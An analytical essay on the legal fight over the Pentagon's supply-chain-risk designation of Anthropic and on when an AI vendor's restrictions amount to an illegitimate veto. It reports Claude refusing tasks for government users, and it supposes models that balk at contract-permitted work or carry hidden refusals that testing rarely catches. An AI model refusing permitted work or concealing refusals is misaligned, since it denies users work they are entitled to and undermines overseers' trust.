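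Katsas's explanation of the threat is persuasive, because on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth said exactly which term Anthropic had to accept to avoid being designated. The explanation accounts less well for why he also barred military contractors from all other business with the company, since that did nothing to secure the missing term or to keep Claude out of weapons. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation under section 4713, whereas Lin was also judging the broader orders, so to that extent both courts could be right. But Hegseth signed the two designations on the same day over the same dispute, and it is hard to believe that one was retaliation and the other was not.

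The majority also excused the department's failure to follow the usual steps beforehand, because they thought those steps would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The department did reaffirm the designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), but Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was "final". If a court excuses officials from hearing the other side because they have already made up their minds, officials have less duty to listen the less willing they are to reconsider.

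### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. She had already sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May. About a week before that hearing, she had been the only judge on another panel who was receptive to Hegseth's arguments in a dispute with a Democratic senator, which suggests that she does not reflexively oppose the Pentagon.

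The case for her conclusion depends largely on Anthropic having stated its restrictions openly. Sabotage works because the victim doesn't know about it. If Tolliver prints its ban on personal files in the contract, the Port Inspection Agency can decline the product, demand a lower price or hire someone else. Judges also commonly use the specific items in a list to interpret a general phrase at the end. Here "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data, which an attacker would do against the customer's wishes, and a published restriction doesn't seem to be the same kind of act.

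The law's history supports this reading. Congress passed the 2018 Act after alarm about Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe different threats.

The best argument for the majority comes from comparing the two statutes. In 2018 Congress had the older law as a model, yet it wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". Judges usually assume that such changes are deliberate. The new wording is therefore a good reason to think that section 4713 can apply to an American company. It is a weaker reason to think that the section covers a limit the company has announced, because "any person" describes who may pose a risk, not what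 that person must do to pose one.

### What the rulings mean for vendors

A company that declines to sell is fairly safe under both rulings. The government may buy elsewhere, and if none of the company's products are in its systems, the company has nothing to manipulate. Anthropic was more exposed because it refused the new terms while Claude was still running inside other contractors' systems.

Insisting on a negotiated term is also lawful under both rulings. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, a vendor can defend its ban in public and in private without becoming a supply chain risk. But under the majority's reading of section 4713, its insistence can count as evidence that it will train the ban into a later model. A prudent vendor might therefore promise in the contract to disclose any new refusals in a model before delivering it, which would address the fear of hidden limits.

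The rulings conflict most over enforcement. Suppose Tolliver trains its next model to refuse to compile files about individuals, as its contract with the port agency provides, and tells the agency before delivery. Lin would see a contractor openly keeping to its agreement. Under the D.C. Circuit's definition, Tolliver has arranged how the model operates, and it isn't obvious that its reasons or the agency's signature change that. The agency would still have to show that excluding Tolliver was necessary and that no milder measure, such as declining to install the new model, would be enough.

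The government's case is easiest to make when a vendor secretly changes the system. If Tolliver hid a new refusal in an update to stop the agency from using the system to choose ships to board, it would be manipulating the product under section 4713. Even under the narrower statute, the agency could point to a concealed act that disabled part of its system, which Tolliver could hardly describe as an open disagreement about terms.

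The judges considered whether Congress had allowed Hegseth to exclude a supplier for this reason and whether he had respected the Constitution. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two bans were wise, or whether a private company should be able to impose them. Whether a vendor's restriction is morally admirable or foolish does not determine whether a government can lawfully exclude or punish the vendor for it.

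### Not buying and stopping others from buying

Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observed that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Lin's March 2026 order blocked the sanctions but let the department switch to other AI companies.

A designation also restricts other people's choices. A defence contractor that considers Claude the best model for analysing radar data may no longer use it in that work. The argument for such a power is reasonable, since a department that has removed a product from its systems does not want a supplier to bring it back inside another product. But the argument applies only to work for the department, as government lawyers largely accepted in California. They said the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from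 using Claude for other customers. A contractor could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Hegseth's post had no such limit. As worded, it would have barred an aircraft maker that sold fighters to the Air Force from using Claude to answer airline passengers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order and argued that it had no legal effect, but its lawyer refused to agree to a court order blocking it. By then, companies had already reacted. More than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the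 full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. This was the company's own forecast in a lawsuit, but the government did not rebut it.

By Nozick's test, Hegseth was threatening Anthropic on 24 February, not merely bargaining, because he said he would cut the company off from anyone affiliated with the department, even though it was entitled to sell to willing customers whose work had nothing to do with defence.

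The September ruling left the narrower exclusion in force. Lin's judgment does not bind the D.C. Circuit, though Anthropic had urged the judges there to give it weight (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight*). Lin struck down the other designation, but contractors still may not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts, which is how MeriTalk described the remaining label's effect in April. Yet in April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which makes it harder to believe that officials regarded the company as a likely saboteur.

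### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court (*en banc*). In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's safeguards, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation. It warns that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if the ruling stands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

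The statutory argument seems the strongest. Every company that trains a model arranges how it will operate, so the majority's definition covers the whole industry, and the statute's real limits depend on the department's judgement about risk and necessity. The retaliation argument depends more on the facts of this dispute, and full courts are usually less interested in correcting a panel's view of the facts.

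A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Earlier supporting briefs had come from an unusually varied group that included retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's direct competitors. Such broad support may persuade a court that a case is important, but it proves little about what "manipulate" means.

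Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump defended the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. It argued that the Pentagon can reasonably worry about a technology if the company that makes it says it could threaten the world. But those warnings are about powerful AI in general and give no particular reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic. Thayer made a better case for the government. He agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

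The government opposed the request on 18 November. It told the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That is hard to accept, because the ruling defines a power that agencies across the government can use against any supplier of information technology. The government could fairly answer that few suppliers will refuse a term the Pentagon calls essential, and even fewer will do so publicly.

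The court will rehear the case in full only if a majority of its active judges vote to do so. Morse thinks they probably will, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. If it grants the rehearing, it will ordinarily set aside the September judgment while it reconsiders the case. The government's separate appeal of Lin's March order was on hold at the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so the Ninth Circuit may also have to decide whether Anthropic lost its place in the supply chain because of what it refused to do or because of what it said.

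## Which of these acts is a veto, and how strong each claim to legitimacy is

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power", a term that political scientists define fairly precisely. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) applies it to any person or group that has to agree before a country can change its policies. The US president, the House and the Senate have vetoes under the Constitution, and the parties in a coalition government have them because of how the political system works. A textbook chapter, also titled *Veto Players*, notes that a veto can arise from the political process without any constitutional rule. A company could therefore acquire one in principle, by making itself necessary.

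Influence alone is not a veto. A newspaper may campaign against a bill until nervous legislators drop it, but they could have passed it without the editor's agreement. The definition is also morally neutral. Tsebelis takes no side on whether vetoes are good, because whether people want policies to be hard to change depends on whether they like the existing ones. Even if Anthropic had held a veto, someone would still have to show that using it was wrong.

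### A test for vendors

Tsebelis wrote about legislation, so his definition needs some adapting. The Port Inspection Agency decides whether to board a ship or compile a file, and Tolliver has a veto over that decision only if the agency can't carry it out without Tolliver's agreement. Being able to block a sale is not enough, because the agency can also block the sale by choosing another bidder, and that would not be a veto over Tolliver's business plan.

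Whether the agency needs Tolliver's agreement depends on whether it can, in time, either get the capability elsewhere or lawfully override Tolliver. Alternatives include a rival's model, an open-weight model and clerks doing the work themselves. An override might be a priority-rated order, or a contract clause that makes Tolliver keep working during a dispute. The deadline depends on the decision. If a suspicious ship sails on Thursday, the agency has until then, but if it wants to reorganise its inspections next year, it has months.

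Some vetoes only cause delay. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them without its consent. A vendor's veto usually only causes delay too, because it ends once the government finds a replacement or gets a court order. If the government's chance to use the system has passed by then, the delay has had the same effect as a permanent ban.

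A refusal to sell is rarely a veto, because the agency loses nothing it was using and normally has time to find another supplier. The Internet Governance Project observes that a competitor willing to accommodate the government can immediately undercut a company that draws a principled line. The Project considers this a weakness in how society governs AI, but such competition also means that the company has no veto. A company would have one if it were the only maker of a model for finding submarines, the navy needed the model this week, and no law allowed the government to compel a sale.

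When the officer signs a negotiated term, it isn't a veto either, because she can still choose another product. It can become one later if the agency needs a banned use and has no other way to carry it out. Even then, a purely contractual ban on a delivered model doesn't physically prevent the use. The agency can break its promise and face the consequences afterwards, which are usually financial. Anthropic's two bans were of this type, and since the Pentagon denied wanting either use, nobody has identified a decision that the bans stopped.

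Whether enforcing a restriction amounts to a veto depends mostly on whose interpretation applies during a dispute. Under the usual federal rules, the contractor has to keep working, so the government can already override its objections. A host with a contractual right to suspend access has a temporary veto, though the agency gave it that power.

A unilateral change to a hosted model can be a veto even when the vendor has no right to make it. If Tolliver blocks the boardings tonight and the agency has no standby, the inspectors can't board, even if a judge awards damages next year. This power also goes beyond an ordinary veto, which preserves existing policy. An American president can veto a bill but can't use the veto to repeal a law already in force, whereas a vendor that cuts off a working service ends an existing arrangement. The phrase "corporate veto" may therefore be too mild for this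 act, though it is too harsh for most refusals.

The Trump administration seems to have doubted that it needed Anthropic's agreement to keep Claude running. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduces the post in which Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. In it, he told the company to be helpful during the phase-out or he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences. He named no law, so the post is poor evidence that he had such a power, but it does suggest that he expected to prevail and so did not regard the company as a veto player.

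### Comparing the claims to legitimacy

Legitimacy needs a separate comparison because a vendor can be entitled to use a veto, and can also act wrongly without having one. For example, if Tolliver blocked the boardings and the agency switched to a standby model within minutes, Tolliver would have broken its contract but would not have stopped the boardings.

| Act | Prior government consent | Notice | Discretion left to the vendor | Harm from interruption |
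|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to sell | Not needed, since the government has no claim to the product yet | Full, because it comes before any reliance | Wide over its own sales, none over the government's other choices | None, though the government may miss out on a better tool |
| Negotiated term | Strong if an authorised official knew what she was accepting | Full | Small once the wording is fixed | Low, because the agency can plan around the limit |
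| Enforcement | Depends on the consent to the original term | Varies with the procedure in the contract | Moderate, since someone has to interpret the term and decide whether there was a breach | Low if the vendor blocks only the banned use, high if it cuts off everything |
| Unilateral change | None | Often little or none | Large | High when the agency relies on the use |

These ratings are for typical cases where the law does not already require the vendor to sell. Refusal rates highest for legitimacy, followed by negotiated terms, enforcement and unilateral change.

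The order depends on how much justification each act needs. A refusal needs very little, because it takes nothing the agency was entitled to. A negotiated term needs valid consent from an official. Enforcing a term needs the same consent, and the vendor must also be right about the breach and respond in proportion. A unilateral change lacks consent, so the vendor must justify it on other grounds, such as a dangerous defect.

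How much each column matters depends on the situation. Consent matters most when the system is running normally, because it settles whose decision the restriction was. When lives are at immediate risk, interruption matters more, and a vendor with a valid contractual right may have a duty not to use it yet.

This is why the order can reverse. Suppose only Tolliver's model can find the container of explosives before morning, and Tolliver refuses to help at a fair price. That refusal is worse than cutting off a team that has spent a month compiling forbidden files, even though refusal normally has the stronger claim. The order can also change when the vendor is not the only supplier. If Tolliver shuts down the whole port because one inspector made one forbidden list, it is enforcing an agreed term so badly that it does more wrong than if it withdrew a rarely used feature without permission,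 after giving three months' notice and a refund.

A change in the middle of a contract can also prevent a grave wrong. Suppose Tolliver learns that the agency's armed officers are using the model's list of ships to find refugees and sink their boats. The contract allows the model to choose ships for boarding and doesn't mention killing. Tolliver should still block the list, because it has a duty not to help with killings that no official can sign away.

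Executives may see a grave wrong in any policy they strongly dislike. John Rawls faced a similar problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) when he asked when citizens may break the law in protest. He asked for a clear and serious injustice, expected people to have tried ordinary means first, and required them to act openly and accept the legal consequences. A vendor could reasonably meet much the same conditions. It should have strong evidence, block only the wrongful use, inform the responsible officials and the courts, and pay damages if it is wrong. If people would die while it waited for an official, it can act first and report at once. A company that changes its system secretly, or because it thinks a policy unwise, does not meet these conditions.

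### The case for a single label

Some people think these distinctions don't matter. An inspector wants to board a ship, the model won't help, and the ship leaves. The result is the same for her, and for the voters who wanted tougher inspections, whether Tolliver refused to sell the feature, had the agency sign a ban, enforced that ban, or imposed a new one that morning.

Wei and Shu make this argument more carefully. They describe how suppliers can narrow a military's choices "without possessing formal command authority" and without any bad intent. Suppliers can put restrictions into the model or its terms, which Wei and Shu call policy injection. Less obviously, officials can adapt to what the leading product will do. If the port agency's model has always refused to compile files, planners may stop proposing work that would need them. The vendor then affects policy without blocking anything,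 and there is no record of a refusal for a court or a journalist to find.

American law can also treat quite different acts alike. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the September ruling focuses on whether a supplier might deny, disrupt or limit a function the government considers necessary. For that purpose, it matters little whether the supplier refused a term or threatened to change a product.

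The same blocked screen can call for different remedies. If Tolliver refused to sell the feature, the agency can look for another seller. If the agency signed a ban, it can renegotiate or leave. If Tolliver misread the ban, a tribunal can correct it, and if Tolliver broke the contract, the agency can claim damages. Officials who call all of these a veto may punish a company for an agreement their own department signed. Some officials do make the distinction. In a post that MeriTalk quoted in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, linked the military's demand for complete access to the fact that Claude was inside its sensitive systems. On that view, a company that never entered those systems has done nothing objectionable.

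This answer does not help the inspector before the ship leaves. If every remedy takes longer than she has, the four situations are the same to her, and the label describes her position accurately. It also does not fully answer Wei and Shu's point about planners who stop asking, because nobody seeks a remedy for a proposal that was never made. An agency can reduce that problem by deciding what it wants to do before checking what the model allows.

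#### Consent under weak competition

The label is also partly justified when an official had little choice but to sign. Tsebelis calls an actor that makes "take it or leave it" proposals an agenda setter. It has to offer something the others will accept, but it can pick the acceptable outcome it likes best. A sole bidder is in much the same position.

The earlier port example shows how much this can matter. Tolliver's system was worth 200 to the agency over two years and the best rival's was worth 170, so before the purchase Tolliver could win restrictions that reduced its system's value to the agency by up to 30. If there were no rival and the alternative were to keep the clerks, who are worth 60, Tolliver could win restrictions that reduced that value by up to 140. The officer who signs has consented in both cases, but without a rival she may have given up most of what made the system attractive.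 Critics can fairly ask whether her consent then means that the public has accepted the restrictions.

She has still accepted them in one important sense. By the baseline test, Tolliver made her an offer and not a threat, because she could have kept the clerks and been no worse off than before. The government is also an unusual customer, because it can pay a competitor to build a rival model, set aside more time or seek a law that compels supply. If it signs instead, it can't later treat the restriction as something Tolliver imposed by force.

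The answer is much weaker when the government can't realistically do without the system. A navy that can't find submarines is in danger, whether or not it was in danger before the vendor came along. The answer also fails if every vendor independently adopts the same ban, because an officer choosing among ten bidders would get the same rule from all of them. In such cases her signature is a good reason for the agency to keep its promise, but it doesn't show that the public endorsed the limit, which is a decision for the legislature.

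#### From a contractual limit to a technical one

The argument that most impressed the D.C. Circuit is specific to AI. An AI company may be able to build its conditions of sale into the product, whereas a company that sells trucks on condition that the army doesn't use them in a certain province can't build that condition into the engine. The AI company both writes the usage policy and trains the model, so if the government rejects a limit in the contract, the company can try to train that limit into the model's next version.

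The majority pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". It also described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of written principles it calls a constitution, which includes weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. These principles are broader than a list of forbidden topics, so a model that has learned a concern for privacy might hesitate over surveillance work even if nobody trained it to refuse such work and the contract allowed it. The majority thought this training could constrain military operations even though Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation,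 according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

If this is right, the acts are hard to tell apart. The government could reject a term in negotiations and later find that the product refuses the use that term would have barred, and no one outside the company could easily tell whether the refusal was deliberate. Wei and Shu describe a related problem they call audit asymmetry, in which an operator who depends on the provider's documentation may be unable to reconstruct why a model suppressed an answer.

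There are good factual replies. The refusals at the CDC were unrelated to the two disputed bans, and nobody has shown that Anthropic trained either ban into Claude Gov. According to Steptoe's summary of the ruling, Anthropic asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms, but the California court recorded only a question from an executive. A buyer of a delivered model can also test each new version and decline to install it.

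Testing is the weak point in this reply. Suppose a new model has a hidden refusal that affects one manifest in 10,000. If the agency tests it on 1,000 manifests chosen at random, it has about a 90 percent chance of missing the refusal (0.9999^1000). It would need to test roughly 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing the refusal at least once. Yet in daily use, at 3,000 manifests a day, inspectors would run into it about every three days. The agency can improve its chances by testing the subjects most likely to cause trouble, such as explosives, but it can't do that for a subject it hasn't thought of.

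The worry about trained limits is real, and a contract can only partly reduce it. But it applies to every company that trains a model, including one that has accepted all lawful uses, because a model can learn an unwanted refusal by accident. This is a reason to require disclosure and thorough testing from all of them, but a weak reason to treat a vendor that openly declined a term as if it had already changed the product.

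### Withholding and withdrawing aid

Several cases fall between refusing a service and taking it away. Moral philosophers have studied the similar problem of whether a person who withdraws help is harming someone or letting harm happen. Most people think harming someone is worse, but it is hard to say which one withdrawing help is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses two examples from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In one, a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net beneath him and runs off to help elsewhere. The man's enemy pulls the net away, and the man dies. In the other, a man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of the man's income to save people in a distant village. He phones to stop the payment, and the villagers die. Both people removed a protection, but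 most of us would say that the enemy killed and that the man who stopped the payment only let people die.

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, explains the difference by who provided the aid, whether it can continue without more from the provider, and whether it has begun to work. On his account, people who withdraw aid merely let harm happen if the aid was their own and it either needed more from them or had not yet taken effect. The man with the accountant meets these conditions, but the enemy does not, because the net was someone else's and was already in place.

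For vendors, this distinction separates hosted models from delivered ones. Tolliver has to supply servers, electricity and staff every day to keep a hosted model running, so when it stops, it withdraws aid that still required its contribution. A delivered model is more like the firefighter's net, since it stays in place after the provider has left. A model that Tolliver has not yet handed over is like the accountant's payment.

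But this seems too kind to a host. If Tolliver switches off its servers while officers are climbing aboard a ship, the servers' need for electricity is hardly an excuse. It matters more that the agency has paid for the service until 30 June. The philosopher Timothy Hall argues that the morality of denying someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it. Matthew Hanser likewise thinks that preventing a rescue is worse than merely allowing harm if the means of rescue do not belong to the person who takes them away. During the contract, the agency has a right to the model for the uses the contract allows but not for banned ones, so Tolliver is closer to the enemy with the net when it blocks an allowed use.

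*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) agrees with much of McMahan's work but objects that he lets morality decide whether someone causes an outcome or lets it happen, which should be a question of fact. On his account, aid can count as needing more from its provider merely because it uses things that rightfully belong to the provider. The article proposes a simpler test, under which people let something happen only if it would have happened had they made no decision. Someone who disconnects himself from a dying patient therefore causes the death, though he may have been entitled to disconnect. By this test, Tolliver causes the interruption whenever it cuts off a running service, whether or not the contract permits it.

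That is probably the clearer use of the word "cause". It also means that proving a vendor caused an interruption doesn't prove it did wrong, and the article itself calls it absurd to forbid people to withdraw aid they could have withheld from the start. The objection does leave a gap, because if the contract decides whether a withdrawal is acceptable, McMahan's distinction can't also be an independent reason for respecting the contract. McMahan says in the abstract of *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* that the intuitions behind the distinction may not be as well grounded as one could wish. Still, his questions help to identify which facts matter in a doubtful case.

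### Borderline cases

Suppose Tolliver tells the port agency on 1 January that it will not renew a contract that ends on 30 June. This is a legitimate refusal to sell. The agency's right to the service ends with the contract, so Tolliver takes away nothing the agency has bought. Six months is also long enough in the port example to connect and test a rival's model, so the agency keeps its ability to board ships.

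That verdict depends on six months being enough time to replace the model. The Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products 220 days after Hegseth's order, so six months' notice would have left it nearly six weeks short. McMahan's original rule also excuses a person who withdraws aid only if he did not create the need for it. McMahan later decided that someone who did create the need can still be letting harm happen, rather than causing it, when he withdraws the aid, but has to answer for having created the need. If Tolliver persuaded the agency to send its clerks away, Tolliver should offer a short paid extension if the agency makes an honest effort to replace the model but runs late.

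Refusing to supply the next model is easier to defend. Suppose the agency runs version 4 on its own machines and Tolliver, unhappy about the boardings, declines to sell version 5. The agency can go on boarding ships exactly as before. Tolliver has withheld a model the agency was not yet using, and unless the contract promised upgrades, it has done nothing wrong. The agency will fall behind, but slowly enough to look for another supplier.

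The case changes if Tolliver hosts version 4 and retires it the day it releases version 5. The agency then loses a working service, so refusing to sell it version 5 amounts to a withdrawal. The case also changes if Tolliver offers version 5 only on condition that the agency stops using version 4 for boardings. If the agency can comfortably stay on version 4, that is ordinary bargaining. If version 4 has a security flaw that only Tolliver can fix, and the contract obliges Tolliver to fix it, the demand is hold-up.

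When Tolliver suspends a team because it suspects a breach, everyone has to act before knowing who is right. For example, Tolliver's logs might show a team searching for the same forty dock workers every night. The team may be compiling forbidden files or checking the night shift's safety certificates. Suspending it withholds something the agency had no right to if the team is compiling files, but takes away something the agency paid for if it is checking certificates.

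The parties can work out in advance how sure Tolliver should be of a breach before it suspends a team. Let *B* be the harm if a real breach continues until an arbitrator rules, and *S* the harm if Tolliver suspends an innocent team for the same period. Suspending does less expected harm than waiting when the probability of a breach is greater than *S* / (*S* + *B*). If *B* is 30 and *S* is 10, Tolliver needs to be only 25 percent sure. If *S* is instead 1,000 because the team guides boats away from mines, Tolliver needs to be about 97 percent sure.

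Tolliver and the agency will disagree about these numbers, which is a good reason to settle them before the purchase. A suspension is legitimate if the contract allows it, the evidence meets the agreed standard, and Tolliver blocks only the suspected use and gets a quick ruling. Such a suspension gives Tolliver a short veto, but the agency has agreed to it and an arbitrator can end it. Without a contractual right to suspend, Tolliver should complain, bring a claim and keep the service running, unless the suspected use is as grave as sinking refugee boats.

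A refusal that Tolliver built in and disclosed before the purchase takes nothing away from anyone. If Tolliver states in the product description that the model will not compile files on individuals, and the agency tests that refusal before buying, the limit has almost as strong a claim to legitimacy as a negotiated term. Nobody at Tolliver decides anything during an operation, so the company cannot approve one investigation and block another. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate," an agency might still be able to exclude such a product, but that would not show that Tolliver had wronged a customer who knew what it was buying.

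A built-in refusal is worse than a contractual ban in one respect, because in an emergency an officer can break the ban and justify herself later, but she can't override the refusal. An agency that buys such a model should therefore keep another way of doing the refused task if it might need to do it lawfully. The disclosure also has to be specific. "Our model respects privacy" is true of many products, and the inspectors couldn't tell from it whether the model will list a ship's crew.

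The case against a vendor is clearest when it announces a new ban during an operation. Officers are already alongside a ship when Tolliver bans the use of its model for boardings and cuts off their access. The contract allowed this use, the officers depend on it, and they can neither find a replacement nor get a court order before something goes wrong. This is a veto by any reasonable definition, and Tolliver has no right to it. If the model runs on the agency's own machines, the announcement doesn't stop the officers from using it and so isn't a veto, though Tolliver is still trying to change the contract unilaterally.

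Only a grave wrong or an immediate danger from the system itself could justify the interruption, and fear about where a policy might lead is not enough. If Reuters is right, Musk cut off Starlink in Kherson because he feared a nuclear response from Russia. That was a serious worry, but it rested on a prediction about Russian decisions, and governments had better information about those than he did. Losing communications, meanwhile, put soldiers at risk immediately. He could have raised his fear with the Ukrainian and American governments and left the service on while they considered it.
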